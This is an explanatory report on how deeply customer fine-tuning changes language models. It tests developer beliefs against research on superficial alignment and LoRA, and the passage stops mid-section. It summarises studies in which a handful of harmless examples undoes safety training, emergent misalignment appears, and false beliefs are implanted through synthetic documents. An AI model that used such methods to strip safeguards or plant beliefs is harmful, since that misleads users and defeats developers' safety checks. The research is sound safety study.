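# How Deep Fine-Tuning Reaches: Common Beliefs Among Developers, Tested Against Evidence

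## What customer fine-tuning is and what developers commonly believe about it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model, either on a smaller, chosen set of examples or against a chosen reward. In customer fine-tuning, a company or developer does this to a model that somebody else built, to suit its own needs. For example, a bank may want replies in its house style, or a law publisher may want better contract review. Many of these customers think of the result as a thin new layer over an otherwise unchanged model. Whether they are right matters because they tend to test only the behavior they trained for and assume the rest is unchanged.

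### How a language model becomes an assistant, and then a custom model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. The result, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may continue with more questions instead of an answer.

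Further training turns the base model into an assistant. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the two usual steps. Instruction tuning trains the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then uses a reward signal derived from people's preferences between answers. Both steps directly update the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Most models offered to customers have already had this training, including the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests.

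OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who use its models, uses "base model" for whatever model the customer starts from, even a finished assistant such as GPT-4.1. To avoid confusion, this report uses "base model" only for the pretrained text predictor and "starting model" for the model as it was just before the customer's training. The "update" is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the starting weights.

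Customers can fine-tune a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example prompts with the responses they want, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but usually only the response tokens count. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. In reinforcement learning, customers supply prompts and a grader. The model attempts each prompt, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* counts more than 25 startups working on this method. Because nobody has to write out correct answers, the dataset may contain no text that shows what behavior the training will produce.

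Either method can change all the model's weights, also called parameters, or train a small set of added ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes full fine-tuning as updating every parameter and calls "parameter-efficient" methods, which use fewer computing resources, the practical standard. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The guide describes these methods as tuning a subset of the parameters, which fits LoRA only loosely, since LoRA freezes all the original parameters and trains new ones.

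LoRA works on the model's weight matrices one at a time. Let W be one such matrix in the starting model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the developer sets it low, commonly somewhere from 8 to 64. The fine-tuned matrix is then

W′ = W + BA

For an input vector x at this point in the network, the model computes Wx + BAx. A reduces x to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to all d outputs. B normally starts as all zeros, so W′ initially equals W and the model behaves exactly as before. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 together, less than 1 percent as many.

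The low-rank form reduces what the computer has to train and store. It doesn't limit how many entries of W′ differ from W, because BA is a full d-by-k matrix and usually almost none of its entries are exactly zero. The low rank does limit how varied the change can be, since BA can respond to x along only r directions.

### Who fine-tunes at the end of 2026

For almost three years, the easiest way for customers to fine-tune a model was through OpenAI, which opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut the platform to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. After 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing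 tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions.

In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI explained that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI was assuming that most customers wanted fine-tuning to make models follow instructions and formats.

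The practice has continued elsewhere, mostly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets developers write their own training loop while the company runs the hardware. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service launched with 14 models and has added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters. Its first users were AI researchers, and demand from enterprises came later. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers a similar service for the open model families Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could also still tune two closed models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, through cloud services.

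Some companies train an open model extensively on their own material. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) names Cursor, C3 AI, Cisco and Thomson Reuters, which moved to this heavier method after simple LoRA fine-tuning improved the target tasks but damaged other abilities. Forrester, the market research firm, adds the legal AI company Harvey and the insurer Travelers, but calls the flow of such models "a relative trickle" across most enterprises. Others fine-tune small models to do one job. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (Choudhari and Singh) describes fine-tuning as a common way to turn small models into customer-support assistants. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports that four small open models alone had about 2,700 tagged derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

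It is harder to say how many developers do this. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 people who build with AI, most of them at organisations with fewer than 100 staff. Of these, 17 percent use open-weight models that their own team has tuned, and 48 percent have no fine-tuning pipeline at all. *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) found that 41 percent of respondents fine-tuned the models they used. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not show a decline.

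The move to open weights removes a default check on side effects, meaning changes in behaviour outside the task that the fine-tuning was for. OpenAI tests each finished custom model in 13 safety categories and blocks models that fail too often, but a developer who tunes downloaded weights on private machines gets no such check unless they arrange one. In Yaron's 2026 survey, 61 percent of respondents evaluate AI outputs by manual review or "vibe checks", and 15 percent by red teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour.

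### Seven beliefs

Seven beliefs about fine-tuning appear in providers' guides, course material, vendors' pages and forum posts. Some writers state them outright, and others give advice that makes sense only if the beliefs are true. These texts are decent evidence of what developers think, but not of how models behave.

The broadest belief is that fine-tuning *changes only style and format*. amBrain's *Fine-Tuning or RAG*, a software firm's advice to businesses from October 2026, recommends fine-tuning for format and tone, and document search for facts. TU Berlin's *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Models*, which is university teaching material, says that fine-tuning "mainly teaches" the task format and the conventions of a domain. tianpan.co's *The Pretraining Shadow*, a practitioner's blog post, calls a company's custom training "a surface coating that will chip under pressure". In a 2025 report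 that Sawers quotes, OpenAI compared a standard GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one, a comparison in which the cloth stays the same.

Researchers know a careful version of this belief as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format. It has serious support, beginning with the 2023 LIMA study, in which a base model became a good assistant after training on only 1,000 examples. But the popular version confuses what fine-tuning is good for with everything it does to a model. amBrain's advice covers only the first, so a developer can accept all of it and still not know what else the training changes. Lin describes a related belief, that alignment training is a removable safety filter on a neutral core.

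One belief about LoRA, widespread enough that people argue against it, is that *a small update is a small change*. A participant in a thread titled *LoRA*, on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists among its benefits that "you don't change the original model" and do not lose previously learned tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting*, an explainer by the vendor ZeroEntropy, says that LoRA "literally doesn't touch the base weights". This is correct about W, but the model that answers customers runs on W′. ZeroEntropy concedes on the same page that every fine-tune trades away some general capability, and another post in the forum thread warns that LoRA comes with no guarantee against forgetting. Red Hat (2026) also tells developers that LoRA reduces the problem somewhat without solving it.

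Another belief is that *the change sits in the last layers*. It is the worst documented of the seven, and no good recent quotation of it turned up for language models. It probably comes from an older practice in image recognition, where engineers often froze a network's early layers, which detect edges and textures, and retrained only the final ones for a new set of categories. Someone who learned that approach could easily assume that language models work the same way, but both full fine-tuning and the usual forms of LoRA affect layers throughout the network.

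Developers also expect that *the effect stays within the subject of the data*. OpenAI's guide tells customers that training will make the model "produce outputs like the ones included in your data", which is true but leaves open what happens to every other output. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), a study of models tuned on a company's own code, quotes a developer who found that the custom model "performed surprisingly well" on work outside that code, although nobody had tailored it to such work. The developer's surprise suggests they hadn't expected the tuning to help there, though a single testimonial is weak evidence of what developers commonly believe.

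Developers often act on the belief that harmless data cannot do harm, though they rarely write it down. When OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 fine-tuning in 2023, it announced that it would screen customers' training data for unsafe content in order "to preserve the default model's safety features". Such screening protects those features only if the danger lies in unsafe examples. OpenAI now tests the finished model as well, so it evidently no longer relies on that assumption. Not all practitioners share the belief either. In July 2025 a member of Hugging Face's forum opened a thread, *Fine tuning and it's effects on model safety*, cited research on safety loss after harmless training, and asked whether others had seen it in their own projects.

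A sixth belief is that *if the target score rises, the rest of the model is intact*. OpenAI's guide tells customers to set aside part of their dataset before training and measure the tuned model on it. This is a sound way to check whether the model learned the task or merely memorised the examples. But a test set from the same source cannot detect changes elsewhere, so a team that runs no other tests is assuming there were none. The guide also says that customers should run their own evaluations before launch. Sabr Research's *Catastrophic Forgetting in Fine-Tuning* warns that the target metric can keep rising while the model loses skills nobody is monitoring.

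The last belief is that *reading the data shows what it will do*. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises customers whose model has grammar, logic or style problems to look for the same problems in their examples. If a tuned model promises to schedule meetings that it cannot schedule, some example probably taught it to. tianpan.co's *The Chatbot That Inherited Your Support Team's Worst Habits* (2026) describes a similar procedure for support transcripts, in which developers list the behaviors the model must not imitate, such as making commitments it cannot keep, then filter out or rewrite every example that contains one. This advice is good and probably catches many faults, since it works for those that a reader can see in a sentence and that reappear in the model in the same form. The belief goes further and assumes that a dataset that passes such a reading will have no other unexpected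 effects on the model.

### How common the beliefs are

The examples show that these beliefs exist, but not how many developers hold them. A limited search found no survey or interview study that asked practitioners about these beliefs.

The closest studies don't measure what developers believe about fine-tuning. *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (2024) sorts posts on Stack Overflow and OpenAI's developer forum into topics, including fine-tuning and dataset management. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (2024) classifies 2,364 forum questions into 26 kinds of difficulty. Both cover only problems that developers post about, and a developer with a mistaken belief about side effects may not notice a problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners about how they evaluate their products, but these practitioners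 prompt and integrate existing models rather than fine-tune them. Yaron's surveys cover tools and habits.

Lin calls the filter picture a folk theory, meaning an informal model that people use to make sense of a technology. Experts can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. This fits the examples fairly well. ZeroEntropy's page, for instance, mentions the frozen weights and the lost capability within a few lines of each other. Lin does not estimate how many people hold the theory, but searched publishers' AI policies for six misconceptions and found explicit instances of all but the one about fine-tuning.

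### Four meanings of "deep"

"Shallow" and "deep" can refer to at least four different things, and people often use evidence about one to settle questions about another.

Depth can mean how large the update is compared with the weights it modifies. For a single matrix, one might divide the size of W′ − W by the size of W, or count the independent directions in the update. LoRA keeps the number of directions small by design.

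It can also mean change in representations, the patterns of internal activation that a model produces for a given input. One measures this by feeding the same text to the starting model and the fine-tuned model and comparing their activations layer by layer. The belief about the last layers is a claim about representations, or can at least be tested as one.

A third sense is breadth of behaviour, meaning how wide a range of inputs the model responds to differently after fine-tuning. A common measure is the KL divergence, the sum over possible outputs y of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), where p and q are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and the starting model give to y. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. On prompts that resemble the training data, a large value may just reflect the intended change, while on unrelated prompts it is a sign of a side effect. A well-known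 example of breadth is emergent misalignment, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes as harmful behaviour in unrelated domains after fine-tuning on harmful data in a narrow one.

Finally, depth can mean how hard fine-tuning is to undo. With LoRA, a developer who has kept A and B in a separate file can simply delete them to get the exact starting model back. It is harder to say how much work it takes to remove a side effect while keeping the skill the customer wanted. Lin lists the assumption that alignment is "reversible and cost-free" among the errors the filter picture produces.

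These senses are easy to confuse, as the "surface coating" post on tianpan.co shows. The post argues that because a handful of harmless examples can undo a model's safety training, even this expensive training must be shallow, and an ordinary company's fine-tuning must be shallower still. If the experiment behind this argument is sound, safety training is shallow in the fourth sense, because it is easy to undo. But the same result would also show that a tiny fine-tuning job can go deep in the third sense, because training on a few harmless examples had an effect far outside their subject.

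## The evidence that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the model already knows

The belief that fine-tuning changes only style and format rests on serious research. In most of it, researchers turned base models into assistants and measured how little data or information this took, so their results concern depth in the sense of how small the update is. One set of experiments also measured how easily further training undoes the change. Little of this research examined how broadly fine-tuning changes behaviour, which is the sense of depth that matters most for side effects.

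### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They reasoned that if later training mainly selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with answers, and used no reinforcement learning. They collected 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the same helpful tone.

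Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of leading assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, Google's Bard's in 58 percent, and DaVinci003's in 65 percent. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

More data of the same kind did not seem to help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many forum answers, the quality of its replies, as graded by ChatGPT, stayed flat. But adding just 30 longer conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples, which were all single exchanges, raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chat from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model how to converse, so they probably made it do reliably what it could already do.

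Careful selection of the examples may not have been essential either. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, picked the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets and consistently beat more elaborate selection methods, including LIMA's. This supports the idea that a thousand examples are enough. But the researchers suspect that long answers work because they contain more to learn from, which fits less well with the idea that there is almost nothing to learn.

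### Comparing the two models token by token

LIMA's evidence is indirect, because it shows that a little training is enough but not what the training changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) directly compared base models with their tuned versions in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

Lin and colleagues first had the tuned model answer a question q, always taking its most probable next token, which gave an answer o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on. Then, at each position t, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer through oₜ₋₁, and ranked every possible next token by the probability the base model assigned it. The place of oₜ in that ranking is its base rank, η. If η is 1, the base model would have chosen the same token. They called a position "marginal" if η is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it is higher.

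Across 1,000 questions, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama-2-7B was the base model's top choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. In three pairs of models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, only about 5 to 7 percent of positions were shifted, meaning that the tuned model chose a token outside the base model's top few choices. The shifted tokens were mostly greetings, connecting words such as "However", and words used in warnings and refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts. They differed most at the start of an answer and gradually less as it went on.

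If the differences are so few, a prompt might supply them. Lin and colleagues wrote one with some instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, and without any change to their weights, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the tuned versions on the team's own evaluation.

This is probably the best direct evidence for the shallow view, but the method gives the base model a lot of help. At every position, the base model continues an answer that the tuned model has already begun, and that it might never have begun on its own. Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important. In an answer of 200 tokens, 5 percent is 10 tokens, and if one of those is a "cannot" near the start, nearly everything after it follows from that choice. Lin and colleagues count the language of refusals as style, which describes the words well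 enough, but for the company running the product, whether the model refuses a dangerous request is more than a matter of style.

### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of fine-tuned models. Nobody has a full list of what a commercial language model can do, so they built small models with abilities they chose.

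In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, mostly with the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, they made every string contain exactly one more b than a, so a model can get every answer right by counting a and adding one, without counting b.

Models that had rarely practised counting b in pretraining relied on this shortcut. They still had the ability to count a, but their performance fell so far that anyone testing them would have concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed it. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons that most interfered with counting a. After they deleted just 5 to 15 of them, the model could count a again, and it became correspondingly worse at the new task. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on each layer's activations,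 and it could usually still read off the number of a's. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the ability in place and added a small "wrapper" that changed how the model used it.

Next, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b, they trained the models on a again to bring back the old ability. Models that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered within about 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely seen b took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only b needed 4,500 steps to learn a, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). Having learned a before therefore reduced the training needed greatly in some cases and fairly modestly in others.

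The researchers found the same pattern in small models that write children's stories. They pretrained these models on stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One such model still put a twist in 12 percent of its stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists again, it put one in 56 percent. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also began at 12 percent, but the same training raised it to only 31 percent after 30 steps and 44 percent after 300.

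These experiments support the view that fine-tuning is shallow in the sense of being easy to undo, at least for tiny models and cautious training. The wrapper was clearest at the lower learning rate, and the higher rate sometimes changed the underlying ability as well. Jain and colleagues warned that if safety training is also a wrapper, a customer could remove it by accident while training the model on something unrelated.

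### How few bits are enough

The hypothesis's original wording relies on terms like "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats", which are vague enough for both sides to claim the same results as support. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate.

They define a task T by the inputs that come up, how often each one does, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A computer program P then has an average score on the task, score(P). The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that level:

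C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use a trained model with weights θ, without the weights counting towards its length, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The second quantity is how long the program still has to be once the model is available. To solve 90 percent of a set of school maths problems without a model, a program would have to contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. With a good model, it might contain little more than a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

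Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest possible. But the true complexity cannot be higher than the length of a program that does the task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs and measured them. Some contained a compressed prompt. Others contained a few compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before using it. The longest contained the weights of a LoRA adapter. The researchers did not count standard software libraries toward a program's length.

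The programs could be very short. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a hundred words of English) brought the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 percent. With a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, it reached 78.4 percent. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

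Reaching a model's best performance could take a far longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, stopped improving at maths only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After the developers had finished their own post-training (all the training after pretraining), lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made hardly any difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the developers had included training problems from the same two benchmarks. The result still matters for customers, who mostly start from finished assistants, because they can then get strong performance on many tasks with a very short program.

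This is the most defensible version of the hypothesis so far, partly because it is a weaker claim than the original. It doesn't define how short a program must be to count as "superficial". The team also couldn't estimate C(T_δ), the program length needed without any model, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin with rests on common sense, which seems safe enough here.

### What a change of style does not supply

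Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of the training from the rest by isolating what a language model can learn in its last step. This step is a single matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything before it in the base versions of Llama-2 and trained only an adjustment to the matrix, minimizing the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the chat version. The adjustment can change which words the model prefers, but not how it processes what it has read. They call whatever the model learns this way superficial knowledge.

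| Test | Model size | Base model | Only the last matrix adjusted | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
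| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On toxicity and safety, the adjusted matrix matched full tuning. On average, it produced 58 percent of full tuning's improvement on maths and 78 percent on truthfulness. The truthfulness result is less clear than the average suggests, because the smaller model got nearly all of the gain and the larger one accounts for most of the shortfall. One maths answer shows what was missing. The adjusted model set out a bakery bill step by step, as the fully tuned model did, and got each line right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

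Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to confine the superficial part to the last matrix. When they tried this method on Olmo3 7B, it produced longer programs and lower scores than their own. Chen and colleagues use "superficial" to mean close to the output, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it to mean that a change takes little information to specify. Both definitions are reasonable, but together the results weaken the idea that fine-tuning is a thin layer on top of the model. Changes that take little information to specify can do more than adjust the final choice of words, and some of the best ones evidently work further inside the network.

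Another objection is that performance often keeps rising with more data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), with b fitted to each model and task. The hypothesis described the format of answers well but the reasoning poorly. When they sorted the wrong answers in maths and multi-step questions by type, format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

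They also found a serious problem with the way LIMA was judged. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test, and the maths copy 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the maths copy's 0.24 percent of the time. The judge favoured the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so the method doesn't always fail. But if a judge can prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a correct one, its results will tend to make it look as if fine-tuning teaches only style.

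When a model's scores rise, it may have learned to use an old ability more reliably rather than gained a new one, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge. The very short programs for maths suggest that much of the ability was already there. Either way, a model that gets three times as many sums right has changed in more than style, contrary to the popular belief.

### Form and facts

Related advice is that fine-tuning teaches form, not facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training data contains facts new to the model.

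The researchers asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked it each question in ten differently worded prompts and collected its most probable answers and many randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

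The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it picked up the known ones. At the point where its test score peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones, which had done no noticeable harm so far. With further training it did learn them, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula predicted the test accuracy, in percent, quite well:

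accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known fact raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, though by less. In the most extreme test, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts for 50 passes through the data. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent at the end.

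"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" only partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. It agrees that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but concludes that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave higher overall accuracy than training on facts it always got right (43.6 percent against 40.5 percent). The question format was the same in both cases, so the choice of examples affected how well the model could use what it knew.

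Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in newer open models but points to a different cause. After a model was trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Accuracy stayed stable when the training left out the unknown facts.

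Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts about invented things. When the new names looked like real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, the models began to make mistakes about real places such as Milan. When the new names were random strings of characters, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the mistakes came from a habit of guessing, it shouldn't matter what the names look like. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly damage old ones that the model represents in a similar way. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

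To remedy this, Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on known facts and kept a copy. They then added a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. LoRA did little better than ordinary fine-tuning at any rank they tried.

Short questions and answers can teach new facts, though slowly and with some drawbacks. Other training data works better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts and measured how firmly the facts took hold. For each fact, they had another AI write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mix with LoRA. They started with a finished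 assistant, so their experiment is closer to what customers do than most of the others here.

One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. After training, the model used the higher figure when asked to write code for a smart oven, and the belief affected its answers about safety rules in commercial bakeries. It mostly kept to the belief when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. It also held firm through four rounds of argument with another AI that pointed out contradictions. When the researchers instead put the false fact in the prompt, the model used it readily but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that special training made models believe facts in their prompts more firmly, but they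 still gave way to pushback more easily than models that had learned the facts from documents.

Beliefs instilled by this method were generally brittle if they contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Unlike the most plausible false facts, such beliefs also left signs in the model's activations that distinguished them from what it had learned in pretraining.

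Teaching the model a single false fact this way usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. LIMA's whole training set, which turned a base model into an assistant, was about 750,000 tokens. So teaching form seems to take much less text than teaching facts, at least when the facts contradict what the model already believes.

The usual advice to supply facts through document search therefore holds up fairly well. Raghavendra and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning, using 100 news events too recent for their model to know. Their best fine-tuned model answered 55 percent of the questions that required it to combine the news with something else it knew. The same model without that fine-tuning, but with the right event in its prompt, answered 71 percent. A company's fine-tuning can still change the model's beliefs, since a dataset meant to teach tone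 may be full of facts that the model may also learn.

### Why little information can still change a lot

The evidence shows that training often has to add surprisingly little information to a model to produce a new behaviour. The amount of information in a change is a measure of how long it takes to describe, whereas its effect depends on what it acts on. For example, changing a single bit can reverse the output of a program of any size. So a small amount of added information doesn't show that the training changed little, though many developers conclude that it does.

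The strongest results for the shallow view also show that a small change to a model can have a large effect on its behaviour. A program of 545 bytes more than doubled a model's score in maths. In the counting experiments, a wrapper that the researchers could disable by deleting 5 to 15 neurons made a model fail at a task it had mastered. Slocum and colleagues could firmly implant false beliefs even with a LoRA update of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, if they trained it on the documents ten times instead of once.

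The definition of task complexity also leaves out side effects. It covers only a program's performance on the task in question, so two programs of the same length can do equally well on that task and behave quite differently elsewhere. Proving that a short, harmless program exists would not show that a customer's training run had produced it.

If the hypothesis is broadly true, it gives a reason to expect side effects from fine-tuning. A base model has learned to continue an enormous range of text, including text by people who are cruel, dishonest or wrong. If later training mainly selects among things the model can already do, a small update can bring out undesirable behavior as easily as useful behavior. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier an open model makes a dangerous task.

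Chen and colleagues report a small example. For comparison, they trained the base versions of Llama-2 on LIMA's 1,000 examples, including 13 in which the assistant fully or partly refuses a harmful request. The harm score on dangerous requests rose from 3.84 to 4.63 for the smaller model and from 4.34 to 4.61 for the larger one. The likely reason is that base models often fail to answer questions at all, dangerous or not. LIMA's examples taught the models to give helpful answers, which they then gave to dangerous questions too.

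## How far the weights move, and why a short distance does not limit the effect

The belief that a small update is a small change owes much to LoRA, which trains only a tiny fraction of the parameters that full fine-tuning does. Depth here means distance, or how far training moves the weights. Researchers measure this distance in several ways, and the same update can be tiny by one measure and as large as possible by another. None of these measures is a good guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

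### Measuring an update

Suppose fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W into W′. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and gives the length of that list. The relative Frobenius distance is

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

If this is 0.01, the update is 1 percent as long as the weights it modifies.

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. The share of parameters changed is the fraction of entries that differ between W and W′. Researchers often report the share that stayed the same and call it sparsity. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors u and v and ignores their lengths. It is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It also works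 for two matrices of the same size if each is read as a list of numbers.

A rank-1 LoRA update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns trains 8,192 numbers, half in the column B and half in the row A. That is about 0.05 percent of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries. But the product BA is a full matrix, so unless some of the trained numbers are exactly zero, the update changes every entry, even though it has the lowest possible rank.

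By contrast, an update to the matrix's diagonal alone would change only 4,096 entries, or 0.02 percent, but have the full rank of 4,096. Neither the rank nor the share of entries changed determines the Frobenius distance. Multiplying B by 100 makes the update 100 times as long but leaves both unchanged. Knowing that LoRA trains 0.05 percent of the parameters helps a developer estimate the cost of training, but not how far the model moved.

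### What LoRA does inside a matrix

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two methods on LLaMA2-7B and on RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

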